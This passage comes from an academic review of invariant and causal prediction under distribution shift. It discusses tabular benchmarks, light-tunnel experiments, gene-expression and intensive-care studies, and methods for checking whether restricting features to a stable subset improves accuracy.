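This is probably the situation in many of the tabular tasks. Zuo and Wang note that survey answers are useful proxies for unmeasured preferences and local conditions when every site runs the survey the same way, but become unreliable when questionnaires, incentives or reporting habits differ. Several of the 16 tasks use one national survey for both source and target, so the questionnaire is usually the same even though the populations differ.

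Nastl and Hardt anticipated much of this. They describe their labels as approximations, accept that the relationships may be confounded, and say that their findings do not contradict the theory. They argue that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, and that advocates of causal methods should now produce real benchmarks where the methods succeed. Machlanski and colleagues agree that the assumptions fail, so the two sides differ mainly on whether this counts against causal methods or against the benchmarks.

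A later version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reuses the same labels to score a classifier built from simple rules. It counts how many of the selected features are labelled causal and compares the count with that from random selection. The invariant version tends to keep choosing causal features as the model grows, while the standard version can stop finding new ones. This is some evidence that invariance carries information about causes, but any errors in the labels also affect the score. The experiment also uses the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data as its two environments, so it tests how well the method recovers causes, not how accurately it predicts in an unseen domain.

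### When source accuracy misleads

One can check whether a benchmark's shift changes which predictors are most accurate by comparing many predictors' accuracy in the source and in the target. In the four-feature example, the predictors that use {1,2}, {1,2,4} and all four features have source risks of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.33. In a target with t = 1, their risks are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.44, so the full-feature predictor is the best in both the source and the target. In a target with t = 3, their risks are 1.00, 0.50 and 1.33, so the full-feature predictor is the worst of the three there.

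Only the second kind of target can show the benefit of dropping X3. According to Zuo and Wang, Salaudeen and colleagues found in 2025 that invariant methods help mainly when spurious correlations shift substantially in the target. A benchmark where source and target accuracy rise together is a poor test of protection against correlations that break in the target, though it may be a realistic test of which model to deploy.

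Source and target accuracy can move in opposite directions on real data as well as in simulations, as Teney and colleagues reported in 2023. Whether a study finds such reversals can depend on which predictors it includes. For example, with t = 3, someone who compared only {1,2} and {1,2,4} would see source and target accuracy improve together and have no reason to suspect a problem.

### The light tunnel

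The light tunnel belongs to the Causal Chambers, a set of physical devices that Gamella and colleagues built for testing statistical methods. It contains a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and light sensors at three positions. Researchers can intervene on most of its settings and largely know which variables affect which. They can therefore produce the kind of shift the theory describes in data with real noise and hidden influences.

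Kühne and colleagues use it for a version of their game between a predictor and someone who responds to it. The outcome Y is 1 if the infrared reading at the first position exceeds 12,500. The experimenters then change the settings at the third position according to Y. They turn on an extra infrared lamp, which raises one reading there, and rotate a polariser, which lowers both. In the three training environments, the infrared reading at the third position strongly predicts Y. In other environments, the lamp and polariser settings depend on Y differently, and in some the dependence is reversed.

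They trained each predictor on 10,000 observations per environment and then held it fixed. An opponent chose from up to 24 of 49 possible environments, looking for the one with the lowest average prediction. The opponent could change the average prediction substantially only for the full-feature predictor, which also had the highest error when the opponent had many environments to choose from.

Stabilised classification had the lowest error once the opponent could choose among five environments. None of the five reverses the lamp or the polariser, but two leave the lamp off while still rotating the polariser. Losing part of the trained pattern was therefore enough to remove the full set's advantage.

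The first causal graph for this experiment, in which the colour settings alone formed the stable blanket, turned out to be wrong. Stabilised classification, which was not given a graph, pointed to the same mistake. It kept only one subset, which contained the colours and both sensors at the second position. If the first graph were right, the colours alone should have been invariant and about as accurate as that subset, so they should normally have been kept too.

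Kühne and colleagues' independence tests gave the clearest results on the pooled training data, with all four p-values below 0.001. In one of the environments, two of the p-values were 0.08 and 0.69, so an analyst with data from that environment alone might have kept the wrong graph. The colour-only predictor was still hard for the opponent to manipulate, but it was less accurate, even in the reference environment, where nothing unusual had happened. An incorrect graph can therefore lead to a predictor that passes every stability check but leaves useful information unused.

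Kostin and colleagues ran two experiments on the same type of apparatus, this time with a few labelled cases from the target. In the first, they predicted one sensor's reading from eight other variables. The three source environments had 10,000 cases each and differed in settings that were not among the predictor's inputs. The target changed a setting that never varied in the sources. The pooled full-feature predictor had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then the predictor based on the intersection of the invariant subsets.

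Anchor regression's weak result makes sense, because it protects only against shifts in directions that appear in the sources. The intersection did better here than in the four-feature example, where it omits a cause that shifts in the target. Kostin and colleagues' procedure, which combines the accepted subsets using target labels, had low error with few labels. With more labels, it also beat the simpler rule of picking the subset with the lowest error on those labels.

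Their second experiment replaces the sensors with a camera. The task is to estimate the brightness of the light source from images, which a pretrained network first converts into 512 numbers. The three source environments form seven non-empty subsets, and training on each with pooled regression, IRM and group DRO gives 21 candidate predictors. When trained on all the sources, the three methods produced nearly the same predictor, and all did badly in the target environment.

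Kostin and colleagues attribute this to the small variety of sources and the flexibility of the image features. With hundreds of inputs, a predictor can fit three similar environments equally well in many ways, so a penalty for differences between them has little effect. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target labels also led to negative transfer here. Only Kostin and colleagues' procedure matched both the best candidate when labels were few and the target-only predictor when labels were plentiful.

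Goddard and Xiang test a harder case, in which the mechanism of the outcome itself may change. Their classifier, which learns part of the relationship from the sources and re-estimates the rest from unlabelled target data, consistently outperformed both standard and invariance-based methods on data from the tunnel. The four tunnel experiments ask different questions, so their errors cannot be compared directly:

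| Study | What changes in the target | Target data used | Best performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühne and colleagues | Effects of the outcome | None | Stabilised classification, once the opponent has enough choice |
| Kostin and colleagues, sensors | A hidden setting not varied in the sources | A few labelled cases | Their procedure, when labels are few |
| Kostin and colleagues, images | Camera or tunnel settings | A few labelled cases | Their procedure |
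| Goddard and Xiang | The outcome's own mechanism | Features only | Their classifier |

Zhang and colleagues also use data from a tightly controlled physical system, but they aim to recover causes, so their experiment does not bear on accuracy in a new environment.

These experiments partly meet Nastl and Hardt's demand for real data where the methods succeed. They show that restricted and adaptive predictors can work outside simulations when a shift breaks strong predictors. However, the researchers created those shifts themselves, so the tunnel experiments cannot show how often hospitals or labour markets change in the same way.

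### Gene expression without an invariant subset

Results are less favorable on biological data. Kostin and colleagues used measurements from single human cells in which other researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. They kept the ten most active genes, picked one at random as the outcome and used the other nine as features. Each suppressed gene defines an environment, and untreated cells provide one more. They discarded the environment in which the outcome gene was suppressed, since suppressing it directly changes the outcome's mechanism.

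The sources were the untreated cells and three of the remaining environments, and the target was the environment whose features had shifted most. Invariant causal prediction rejected all 512 subsets of the nine features, even when the researchers ran it on only some of the environments. In that case, the method predicts a constant.

Kostin and colleagues suspect that the many unmeasured genes act as hidden common causes, and that some of the relationships may be nonlinear. The test assumed linearity, so rejecting every subset shows only that no linear relationship on these nine genes was stable. Some subsets might pass a more flexible test, or a test on data with more genes. Even so, someone who needs a prediction now has no shortlist of stable subsets from the source data.

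The researchers therefore gave their procedure all 512 subsets and between 5 and 60 labelled target cells. The invariance test contributed nothing in that setting, so any gain comes from the labels and from having many candidates to combine, and is not evidence for invariance. The evidence is also limited because they measured the error on only 62 cells, and because they chose the most extreme target, which makes the comparison harder than a typical one.

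### Intensive care, bicycles and incomes

Applied studies have had more success with methods that keep unstable features but give them less weight, or use them only in some cases. In the largest of these studies, Londschien and colleagues used nine intensive-care databases and found that anchor regression improved predictions on databases not used for training. The gains were largest where the new database differed most from the training databases, as expected if the penalty protects against real shifts. But anchor regression keeps all the features, so the result supports giving unstable features less weight and provides little evidence about dropping them.

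The same study compares predictors as the amount of data from the new hospital grows. With very little data, the external model is the best choice. With a moderate amount, refitting the external model to the new hospital's patients is worthwhile, and with a lot, the external data no longer help. A comparison between invariant and full-feature predictors can therefore give different results with 20 labelled patients than with 20,000, so a study that tests only one of these amounts cannot show which predictor is better for a hospital with the other.

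Zuo and Wang apply their adaptive method to bike-sharing records and to income data from the American Community Survey. They report that it outperformed fixed causal, invariant and full-feature predictors on both datasets.

Nastl and Hardt's income task comes from the same survey as these income data, and it was one of the clearest wins for the full-feature predictor. If a method that switches between subsets can beat the full set on data of this kind, the non-causal features are probably useful in most environments and harmful in a few. Nastl and Hardt could not have detected this pattern because they used a single test set per task. This explanation is a guess, though, because the two studies may divide the data differently.

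### Checking whether a restriction helped

An analyst with several environments can hold out each in turn and compare the restricted and full-feature predictors on it. The analyst has to rerun the whole procedure each time, including the invariance tests and the choice of subset, so that the held-out environment doesn't influence the result. With ten held-out environments, the 42-hour search on Liu and colleagues' Alzheimer's data would take more than 17 days. Evidence builds up slowly, because even if two predictors are equally good, one or the other will win in all five of five environments about one time in 16.

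When a held-out environment has plenty of outcomes, the analyst can find out why a predictor did badly by refitting it there. The table shows this for the four-feature example at t = 3. Refitting the same features removes the error caused by instability, and then adding all the other features removes the error caused by leaving them out.

| Features | Risk when fitted on the source | Risk when refitted on the target | Cost of instability | Cost of omission |
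|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 9.00 | 1.67 |

If the full set's loss from instability is close to zero, the restriction has only discarded signal. At t = 0, for instance, {1,2,4} still has a loss of 0.17 from omitted features and gains nothing in return. In the last row, the restriction discarded signal and didn't achieve stability either. Nastl and Hardt's causal sets may have failed in the same way, because their shift gaps were no smaller than those of the full sets. Refitting each set on the new domains would show how much of the loss came from omitted features and how much from instability.

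Random subsets of the same size are also a useful baseline for the restricted predictor, because five features chosen from 7,491 will usually predict worse than all of them, however they were chosen. If the chosen five are no more stable than five random ones, selecting them on causal grounds has not improved stability. As the diabetes task showed, a constant prediction is another useful baseline, especially when the outcome is rare.

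An analyst who relies on a causal graph should test the independences it implies, both in each environment and in the pooled data. The light tunnel example shows that these tests matter even when the predictor seems stable. If a feature is redundant according to the graph but clearly improves accuracy in every environment, that is a sign that the graph is missing something.

The restricted predictor's error can rise in a new environment even when its features are stable. In Kühne and colleagues' nonlinear simulation, the error of the parents-only predictor rose as the opponent gained freedom, although the outcome noise had a variance of 0.16 in every environment. The entire rise came from estimation error, because the opponent moved cases to where the fitted model was inaccurate. For the stable blanket, about 80% of the rise came from cases that were inherently harder to predict. Refitting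 with different amounts of source data helps distinguish these explanations. When the researchers increased the training sample from 1,000 to 50,000, the errors of both invariant predictors became steadier across environments, while the full-feature predictor remained just as sensitive to the shift.
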